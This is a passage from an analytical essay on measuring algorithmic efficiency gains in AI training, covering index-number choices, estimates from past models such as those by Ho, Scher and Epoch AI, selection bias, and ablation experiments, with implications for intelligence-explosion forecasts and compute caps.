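The total still depends on the order of events if we average the two references at each link, as a Fisher index does. The adoption link becomes √(2 × 1.78) = 1.89 in the first history and √(3.17 × 2.62) = 2.88 in the second, so the totals are 18.9 and 28.8. If the gain instead shrank with scale, as 2 × (C/1e24)^(−0.2), late adoption would give the lower total, 12.6, while early adoption would still give 20.

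This resembles the chain drift in the prices of discounted detergent, but the consequence is worse here because two developers with identical models could have different effective compute just because one adopted a technique earlier. Nobody could rank models or set a legal threshold with such an index.

A statistician could fix this by publishing one sequence of reference methods, with a stated compute scale at which the index switches from each to the next, and applying it to every developer. If the index switched to the new method at 1e24 FLOP, the total in the example would be 20 regardless of what the developer did first. The switching scale would still be a choice, since switching at 1e25 FLOP would give 31.7, but it would be the same for every developer.

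### The same models against LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues show that two reasonable references can give very different growth rates. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. The method stays the same across the series while compute grows exponentially each year. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but their gain over dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at a factor of 2.

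All of the 63% comes from applying one unchanged method at larger scales. A forecaster who mistook it for the pace of invention would expect researchers to find another 63% improvement next year, although nobody in the example has discovered an improvement since the series began. Gundlach and colleagues stress that this is separate from the familiar warning that progress may stop. As long as compute keeps growing, a series can show rapid progress relative to a fixed old method even when there is no progress relative to the methods in use.

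The zero growth rate is partly an assumption, because Gundlach and colleagues took the constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models from earlier work and didn't train such models themselves. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense Transformers keeps growing with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 1e22 FLOP, and the other estimates 20× at only 1e20. Those estimates are hard to reconcile, but if either study is right about the direction, the growth rate against dense Transformers is above zero, and the gap between the two references would narrow but not close.

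An old reference also requires extrapolation, and the result is sensitive to the scaling exponents. The latest version of the paper puts the total gain over LSTMs at 3,360× for 2023 budgets. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the LSTM curve still fixed to the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP, that total could be as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×.

### Two ways for a company to calculate its gain

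Much of the interest in these growth rates comes from the debate about a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the methods for training their successors, so that progress accelerates even without more compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argued that the benefits of the largest past improvements had appeared only with a lot of compute, which would slow the loop.

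Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees about the direction and doubts that the effect is large. Many models of the loop depend on a ratio called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

In the standard version, an explosion follows if r is above 1. Past data inflate the numerator of r if compute grew after researchers found a method, because the added compute made the method more valuable without further research. That would not happen in an explosion with fixed compute.

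Davidson uses invented numbers to show two ways a company could calculate its gain. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3e25 FLOP.

The first way is to estimate how much compute the company's 2025 methods would need to match the 2026 model. If their scaling curve gives 1e26 FLOP and the company used 3e25 FLOP for the 2026 model, the gain is 1e26 divided by 3e25, or about 3.3. Davidson guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations of this kind.

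The second way holds compute at the 2025 level. The company trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods and 1e25 FLOP, and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5e25 FLOP to match it, so the gain is a factor of 2.5.

Even this modest difference could matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume for a rough calculation that research inputs triple each year. With that assumption, Davidson's numbers give r = ln 3.3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.10 by the first calculation and ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3 = 0.83 by the second, on opposite sides of the threshold. The numbers are made up, so this says nothing about whether an explosion is likely, but it does show how little error the question can tolerate. In simulations for GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases, and the rate of efficiency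 progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether it would. (Efficiency there means research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI already performs, which is broader than training efficiency.)

### Does frequent measurement solve the problem?

Davidson thinks the bias is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so the two calculations should nearly agree.

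We can test this with the earlier example by supposing that the whole change takes a year and comparing one measurement at the end with twelve monthly measurements multiplied together. The table gives the efficiency gain for three possible histories. In the gradual one, compute rises by 21% a month, and a twelfth of the change in method, including the change in slope, happens each month.

| History | One annual measurement: new compute / old compute | Twelve monthly measurements: new compute / old compute |
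|---|---|---|
| New method first, then scaling | 3.17 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Both gradually | 3.17 / 2.00 | 2.36 / 2.28 |
| Scaling first, then new method | 3.17 / 2.00 | 3.17 / 3.17 |

Davidson is right that the two calculations converge. They differ by 58% with annual measurement and by at most 4% with monthly measurement. If developers adopt each method as soon as someone finds it, the monthly figure in the first row is also the right one for a world with fixed compute.

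In the last row, both monthly calculations give 3.17, but this figure still depends on the tenfold growth in compute. If researchers knew about the method all along and the developer waited until it was worth the effort, a year with compute held at 1e24 FLOP would have brought a gain of only 2. Measuring every day would not reveal this dependence, because adoption happens at a single compute scale.

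Late adoption seems common. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory rather than training FLOP. It did little for the small models on which researchers tested it in 2019, but became important as models grew. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If a method does nothing at small scale, developers will naturally adopt it only after compute has grown.

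Another complication arises if researchers hadn't yet found the method at the smaller scale. Forethought argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice, because a crude version of the new idea can then beat a carefully tuned version of the old one. If compute had stayed at 1e24 FLOP, researchers might not have found the method, and the gain would then have been 1. Josephson reports Davidson's answer that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that what leading companies now call a small experiment would have been enormous a few years ago.

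Frequent measurement makes the bias small only if developers adopt methods promptly and would have found them without the extra compute. A company could check the first condition by looking in its own records for when its researchers first tested each method and at what scale. The second condition is much harder to establish because it concerns experiments that nobody ran.

### Methods waiting for compute

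An extreme version of late payoff appears in Cunningham and colleagues. With A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute, the usual model is

capability = A × T

Researchers who use it calculate A by dividing capability by compute, much as economists attribute to technology whatever growth in output the inputs don't explain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with

capability = min(A, T) × T

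where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better methods help only up to the level that compute can support.

Suppose A stays at 40 while compute rises from 10 to 20 and then to 40, and capability rises from 100 to 400 and then to 1,600. Capability divided by compute goes from 10 to 20 to 40, so measured algorithmic efficiency quadruples although the methods never changed. If compute had stayed at 10, capability would have stayed at 100 even if A had risen from 40 to 4,000.

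Nobody has fitted this formula to data, and no real method behaves so abruptly. But it shows that we can measure progress while compute is growing even if progress would end once compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. Epoch AI is more hesitant, because the conclusions about runs of 1e23 FLOP rest on experiments below 1e18 FLOP.

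Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the past may be a poor guide to progress under fixed compute. Developers may have found methods that favor large runs because they were planning large runs. If they expected compute to stay flat, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that get more from the same budget, as academic groups already do to some extent. The historical gain at fixed compute would then understate what researchers could achieve if compute stopped growing.

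### When the old method cannot reach the result

The comparison is most awkward when no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one. Suppose the old method's loss can never fall below 2.0 and the new method reaches 1.9. The frontier gain is then undefined, as Gundlach and colleagues note for any method whose performance levels off, and so is the geometric mean. Only the new method can serve as the reference, because it can reproduce the old method's results but the reverse isn't true.

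An index can still link the two methods at a capability level that both can reach, and measure everything above that level in units of the new method's compute. But the link should not be close to the old method's limit. The compute the old method needs rises without bound as it approaches that limit, so a statistician could produce almost any gain by moving the link slightly closer.

A new paradigm can make the index depend heavily on the reference method, even if the old method has no ceiling. Suppose that doubling compute with a new kind of training adds as much capability as multiplying it by 1,000 did before. A tenfold increase in compute with the new method would then count as a factor of about nine billion if the old method is the reference, and as a factor of 10 if the new one is. Both figures describe the same improvement in capability, so reporting the first without naming the reference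 would badly mislead readers.

### Which base suits which question

For historical comparisons, both endpoints are known, and the fairest summary is the geometric mean of the figures from the two references, reported alongside both figures. In the example, this gives 23.8, with a range from 17.8 to 31.7. A report that divides credit between research and spending should list the joint factor of 1.58 separately. Over a decade or more, the extrapolation becomes too long, and a common sequence of reference methods is safer than a single old reference or a separate chain for each developer.

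A forecast in which compute keeps growing should use the best current method as its reference. The next tenfold increase, from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP, then counts as a factor of 10, and the forecaster reads the resulting capability from the current method's scaling curve. With the old method as the reference, the same increase would count as a factor of 15.8, and reading capability from the old method's curve would give the same prediction. But a forecaster who applies the 15.8 to the current method's curve counts its steeper slope twice.

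If compute keeps growing at a constant rate, the slope needs no separate treatment. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) therefore leaves scale-dependent progress out of its model, because it would only multiply another growth rate by some factor. In the worked example, compute growth of 4.1× a year, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as the historical rate for notable models, would raise the gain over the old method by 33% a year with no new ideas. That trend would last only while compute kept growing at the same pace.

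With compute held fixed, the right comparison is Davidson's second one, made at the scale of the largest runs when researchers first found each method, which gives a gain of 2 in the example. Neither 3.17 nor the geometric mean is suitable, because both include some benefit from later growth in compute. Even the correct figure is a weak guide to future discoveries. Forethought points out that it could be too high or too low, since each compute scale may have its own stock of improvements to find, and the stock at 1e27 FLOP need not resemble the one at 1e22.

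The same comparison matters for legal limits on training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 1e24 FLOP. Its drafters note that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would have 243 times as much effective compute after five years as it did at the start, which is a strong argument for restricting research as well. But Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach and colleagues as finding progress of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier, which compounds to 7.6× and 98× over five years. None of the three annual rates comes from training old and new methods side by side at 1e24 FLOP, which is the comparison a regulator would need.

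## Estimates from the record of past models

Most estimates of the efficiency gain come from models already trained. Researchers collect each model's release date, training compute and performance, then estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same performance. This method costs little and covers training runs that are too expensive to repeat. But the record is a poor substitute for an experiment, because developers chose those runs for their own reasons.

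### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or 1.7× a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses this as the historical rate. That rate holds only for one task and one level of accuracy. Efficiency improved much faster in translation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 system on English–French translation with 61 times less compute, which is a doubling about every six months.

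In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a scaling formula with a time trend to data on many image classifiers, instead of comparing only classifiers that reached one level of performance. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. GovAI quotes their 95% interval as 4 to 25 months, or an 8-fold to 1.4-fold reduction each year.

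### The augmented scaling law

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They started from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which treats the size of the model and the amount of data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both grow exponentially with the calendar year Y:

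L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. Effective parameters grow at α_year/α a year and effective data at β_year/β. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the efficiency gain grows at the sum of the two rates. If those rates were 0.30 and 0.69, the sum would be 0.99, and the compute needed for a given loss would halve every ln 2 ÷ 0.99 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months.

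Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models with scores on one of three standard test texts, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. About 60% had all the information needed for the analysis, which left 231 models from 2012 to 2023, spanning more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. The main analysis dropped about 50 more by keeping at most three models from any one paper, because a paper's models tend to share the same methods. They tried around 90 versions of the formula, testing each on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version has no floor and uses a separate A and B for each test text, but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three.

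The preprint gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS gives about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Both central estimates round to 3× a year, but the preprint's interval runs from 1.8× to 6.3× a year and the published one from 1.5× to 64×. Epoch AI attributes the wider interval to updated data, though it labels it a 95% interval. People still use the narrower interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its rate of 2 to 6× a year, which matches the preprint's range, from a 2024 study.

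If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute by 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues are wary of this extrapolation. Their data don't show even a 10,000-fold gain from better methods, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to reveal one.

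### The formula as a hedonic regression

This method is very close to the time-dummy regression that price statisticians use. To see why, drop the floor and suppose that the model is so large that only the amount of data limits it. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀)

and solving for the data needed gives

ln D = (ln B − ln L)/β − (β_year/β)(Y − Y₀)

The amount of data takes the place of the price, and −ln L takes the place of quality. The only difference is that a linear time trend replaces the separate dummy variable for each period. The quality-adjusted "price" falls at β_year/β a year, the time coefficient divided by the resource coefficient. If a year of progress lowers the loss as much as doubling the data does, the yearly gain is 2×.

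Like other time-dummy regressions, this one uses a single set of exponents for all periods. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred version. The data therefore don't establish whether the gain depends on scale.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used actual time dummies in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and fitted

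log-odds of score = β₀ + β_c log₁₀ C + δ_t + ν_j + ε

where δ_t is the effect of the release period, ν_j is the effect of the developer and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. Moving from the first of three periods to the last raised them by 0.692. The efficiency gain is therefore 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year, close to the figure from Ho and colleagues for an earlier period and a different measure.

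But the agreement depends on which models the regression includes. The same calculation can be repeated with the coefficients that the appendix gives for smaller samples.

| Sample | Compute coefficient | Time coefficient | Gain between first and last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× |
| 122 models from major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× |
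| The 61 of these with more compute | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× |

The time coefficients in the second and third rows are not statistically different from zero. The last row might mean that methods improved much more for large models, or it might come from a poor estimate of the compute coefficient in a small sample. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of parameters and data for large proprietary models, and they call these estimates very uncertain.

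### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Developers usually introduce more compute and better methods in the same release. A regression can separate their effects only if the data include models that break this pattern, such as an old model trained with unusually high compute or a new one trained with unusually little. Large old models are rare, and although small new ones are plentiful, many are distilled from larger models, which makes them look more efficient than they are.

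The line capability = k × ln C + b, in which better methods raise b, shows how much depends on the compute coefficient k. If the capability of the best models rises by G a year while their compute grows by a factor of m a year, then

yearly efficiency gain = e^(G/k) ÷ m

Benchmark scores give a fair idea of G, and estimates of training compute do the same for m. But k, the effect of compute with methods held fixed, is in the exponent and cannot be estimated from the trend of the best models over time. A researcher who underestimates k will give too little credit to compute and too much to better methods.

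### A rate of progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by estimating k separately, from families of models that share the same methods and data. This first required a single capability scale for models tested on different benchmarks. That scale became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C_m (here C stands for capability, not compute) and the benchmark's difficulty D_b:

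score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Psychologists use nearly the same formula to compare students who sat different exams. It works as long as the groups being compared have some tests in common. If one group of models took an easy test and a medium one, and another group took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links the two groups, much as reference machines link successive versions of a processor benchmark.

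The paper fits this formula by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. Only differences between capabilities matter in the formula, and the units are arbitrary, so the authors set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit uses no information about release dates or compute, since a scale that already assumed a link with compute could not be used to measure that link.

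Epoch AI has since changed the fitting method. According to its *Methodology*, the current index uses Bayesian statistics to give a range of plausible values for each model, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model's index value must rise by about 35 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. In September 2026, the highest value on Epoch AI's index was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

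To estimate the rate of progress, the paper plots capability against the logarithm of training compute within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The slope of each line is k, which averages 0.168. The paper then uses k to calculate b for other models and measures how fast b rose among the most capable ones, excluding those believed to be distilled. It rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

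| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

The estimate is based on only 12 models. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 slope as suspect but includes it for lack of a good reason to exclude it. Putting the excluded distilled models back in added a fourth model family and gave a central estimate of 5×.

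The formula with G, k and m reproduces these results. The best models improved by about 0.55 capability units a year, and according to GovAI their compute grew 4.5× a year. With k = 0.168 the yearly gain is e^(0.55/0.168) ÷ 4.5 = 5.9×, and with k = 0.12 it is 22×. Cunningham and colleagues use a larger compute effect of 6.5 points on the current index per unit of ln C, or 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute. The average Llama slope, converted to this index with the two anchor models, is only 4 or 5 points per unit of ln C. Using 6.5 in the formula instead would cut the yearly gain from 6× to roughly 2×.

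The trend in capability may also have changed. The paper finds a break in April 2024, after which the best models improved at 0.689 units a year, up from 0.352. If k stayed at 0.168 and compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the yearly gain from algorithmic progress would have jumped from 1.8× to 13×. That could explain why studies of recent models tend to find faster progress than older studies did. But the evidence for a break is weak, because the paper's method also detected acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

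The estimated gain also depends on how ECI scores are spaced, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this spacing comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Its author suspects that the apparent acceleration of 2024 could be an artefact of measurement. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single number can reproduce both patterns. This is less of a problem when comparing AI models with one another, since their strengths are more alike.

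### Lines through the most efficient models

Scher measured the catch-up gain more directly, using models from 2023 to 2025. Scher scored capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set a threshold at every fifth point. For each threshold, Scher selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a straight line to them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. The median across thresholds was 16× a year. An average weighted by Scher's judgment was 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. Both estimates include some gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out.

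One reader objected that the result depends on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, the next efficient model to reach it looks like a huge advance. The reader expected that, without those two models, the result would fall towards earlier estimates.

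Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average dropped to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×. There were also falls of 16 to 26× a year at several thresholds where neither model sets the line. The reader accepted that the original claim was wrong, but noted that dropping two models still changed the average a good deal. The reader also thought the method was unreliable because the results for individual thresholds ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year.

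The reader's worry describes a real weakness of the method, even though those two models did not explain the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same threshold with roughly a tenth of the compute, but training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. GPT-4 is the starting point at the lower thresholds because it is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Weaker models had probably passed some of these earlier with less compute, but they lacked either a score or a compute estimate.

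Fitting the trend to record-setting models adds its own bias. Suppose 20 models are equally efficient and estimates of their compute are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of the 20 estimates will then be about a quarter of the true figure. As more models come out, the record keeps falling even if methods don't improve. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of 200× a year because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong.

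The study by Mertens and colleagues shows how far record-setters can differ from the field as a whole. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, while progress common to all developers came to 7.5×. Most of the rest was due to a more efficient developer. Record-setters are the right models to follow when estimating how soon a small group could train a dangerous model, provided that the group could copy their methods, but they overstate the field's overall progress.

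Despite their argument, Scher and the reader made similar predictions. Scher predicted, in effect, that the compute needed for one high score would fall by about 20× over the following year, and the reader predicted about 13×. Scher's 80% interval for catch-up progress was 2× to 200×.

### When better methods influence the choice of compute

Under the augmented scaling law, all developers have equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines what happens when some developers have better methods than others and they choose their compute with some knowledge of how good their methods are.

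Whitfill works through the simplified case in which only data matters. Let ε be the amount by which a developer's methods are better than the average for the year. The true relationship is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − β ε

but the regression leaves ε out because nobody observes it. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression credits data with some of the benefit of the methods. It then overestimates β and underestimates progress. If developers with better methods use less data, the error goes the other way.

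Write r for the true rate of progress, β_year/β, and g for the yearly growth in ln D. Let V be the variance of ln D around its time trend, and c the covariance of ln D with ε. Whitfill's results for a large sample then simplify to

estimated β = β × (1 + c/V)

estimated rate = (r + g) × V/(V + c) − g

When c = 0, the estimated rate equals the true rate, r. Suppose r is 0.45 and ln D grows by 1 a year. The regression then gives 0.21 if c is a fifth of V and 0.81 if c is minus a fifth of V, so a modest link between methods and data can halve the estimate or nearly double it. The error grows with g, so it is largest in periods of rapid scaling, such as the one all these studies cover.

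Whitfill also ran simulations with the actual dates and dataset sizes that Ho and colleagues used, setting the true rate to 0.45. The average estimate was 0.165 when the correlation between ln D and ε was 0.5, and 0.93 when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much Whitfill assumed that methods vary between developers.

The direction of the bias is unclear. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make c positive. But a company whose methods are good enough to succeed with a modest training run has less reason to pay for a large one, which would make c negative. Whitfill compares two estimates of β. Experiments that hold methods fixed give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues get about 0.04. If selection caused that gap, a "first-pass" estimate is that Ho and colleagues overstate the exponential rate of progress by a factor of nine, and their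 3× a year would shrink to about 1.1×. In Epoch AI's survey, Ho calls this potentially devastating.

Selection alone is unlikely to explain the factor of nine, though. To shrink β to a ninth of its true value, c would have to be −8/9 of V, and the second formula would then give an estimated rate of 9r + 8g. Even if datasets grew by only 20% a year and methods didn't improve at all, the regression would give a rate of about 1.5, well above the rate of about 1 that Ho and colleagues found for data and parameters combined.

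Much of the gap more likely arises because the experiments fit a formula with a floor, while Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has none. Suppose the loss is 2.0, of which more data could remove only 0.25. With an exponent of 0.37, doubling the data cuts that part by 23% and the whole loss by 2.8%. Without a floor, an exponent of only 0.04 gives the same 2.8%. The time coefficient shrinks in the same proportion, so the rate of progress hardly changes. Ho and colleagues found that including a floor made little difference to the halving time. Whitfill allows that the two values of β could differ for many reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

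That still leaves a serious problem, a bias of unknown size and direction. The developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' regression remove persistent differences between companies, but not differences between one company's own models. After allowing for date and developer, the model at the 90th percentile was still 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. Estimating k from slopes within a single model family avoids the problem, but few families have enough published data. Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed some developers' compute without affecting their methods. A chip shortage that hit some companies harder than others might qualify. Experiments that retrain models with old and new methods avoid this bias because the researcher sets the compute for each method.

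### Survey figures and best guesses

The main estimates from past models are as follows.

| Study | Period | Performance measure | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | From 2012 | Image classification | 2.5× (1.4× to 8×) |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro | About 3.5× |
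| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | To 2025 | ECI | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 16× to 60× |

The higher figures come from recent models and from measures that include some post-training, so part of the spread may be real. Some of it also comes from differences in method, since Scher follows only the models that set records. The studies also overlap, because Anson Ho led two of them and Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database. Agreement among all six would therefore be weaker evidence than it seemed.

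Ho reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. Besides several of these studies, the review covers one by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker that estimates progress of 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×. It also makes a simple comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which used about the same amount of training compute. The newer model did far better on a general-knowledge benchmark, which implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. Ho concludes that the evidence is "pretty shoddy" but that progress of several times a year is likely. Ho's best guess is 10× a year (80% interval 2× to 50×), counting all training compute, including post-training.

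Raising the estimate from "several times" to 10× is a judgment about post-training, which the regressions mostly leave out because developers rarely disclose how much compute it took. There is some evidence that the effect is large, since Epoch AI earlier estimated that the first reasoning models brought a gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But that gain came in a single step, so it is weak evidence about a yearly rate. Benchmarks may also overstate progress if developers train for the tests, though Ho thinks this justifies only a small correction.

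Ho also applies the guess to a longer period and finds the result hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two models' designs don't look different enough for that. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better training data and a few methods whose benefits grew with scale. Ho allows that progress may also have sped up, in which case 10× might describe only the last few years.

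Other guesses are lower. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested about 4× a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecaster's review, gives an estimate of about 6.3×.

Policy researchers have started to quote the whole range of estimates. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. The paper's concern is that someone could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on hardware that nobody monitors. If the compute needed to train such a model first had to fall 10,000-fold, that would take more than eight years at 3× a year and a little over two at 60×.

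A newer figure, from GovAI in October 2026, is much lower than Ho's. Its author, Karthik Tadepalli, pools four estimates and arrives at 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a rate of about 3× that *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives from the prices of AI services, because he wants to know how cheaply finished models can do research. He splits the other half equally among the results of Ho and colleagues, those of Erdil and Besiroglu, and a figure from retraining experiments that counts only gains independent of scale. This last figure is just 1.1× a year, which lowers the average. The pool includes neither Scher's estimate nor the one based on the ECI, so it provides little evidence on whether training efficiency has improved faster since 2023.

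## Experiments that retrain old and new methods

Researchers can avoid the selection bias in estimates from past models by training new models with both the old and new methods. In an ablation, they replace one component of a method and keep the rest fixed to measure what that component contributes. In a scaling experiment, they train models of several sizes with each complete method and compare the curves of loss against compute.

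*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses both designs. Its latest version revises several figures that other writers still quote. For example, the total efficiency gain by 2023 is now 3,360×, down from 6,930× in an earlier version.

### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and swapped individual components for older equivalents. They trained each version with at least three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. Then they compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. A model with that loss performs poorly, typically giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%.

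| Component | What it does | Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Tells the model where each token stands | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Position of normalization | Keeps values inside the network in a workable range | After each block to before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | As above | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Activation function | Adds a nonlinear step | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
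| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the learning rate during training | Older schedules to cosine | Under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into parameter updates | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

No single change reaches 2×. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do.

Weak baselines are one reason. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer, with ten alternatives. The inventors of several of these had claimed to double the speed of training. But tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

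Tuning could also explain part of the shrinkage. Wen and colleagues tuned the optimizers directly on models of up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports gains that persist at larger sizes when researchers adjust the learning rate and a related setting according to a rule as the model widens. Uneven tuning can therefore create an apparent gain or make a steady gain look as if it depends on scale.

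### Why separate gains do not multiply

To see how improvements interact, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55× for the modern Transformer over the Retro version, but the measured gain was 1.33×. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so the four Transformer components account for nearly all of the error in the LSTM comparison.

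Removing improvements one at a time and multiplying the measured gains can overstate their combined gain. Suppose an old recipe needs 10 units of compute to reach some loss. Improvement A alone cuts this to 9, improvement B alone cuts it to 8, and the two together cut it to 4. Removing A from the complete recipe raises the compute from 4 to 8, a factor of 2. Removing B instead raises it from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. The product is 4.5, but the real gain is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. The product is too large because both measurements include the extra benefit of combining A and B, so multiplying them counts that benefit twice.

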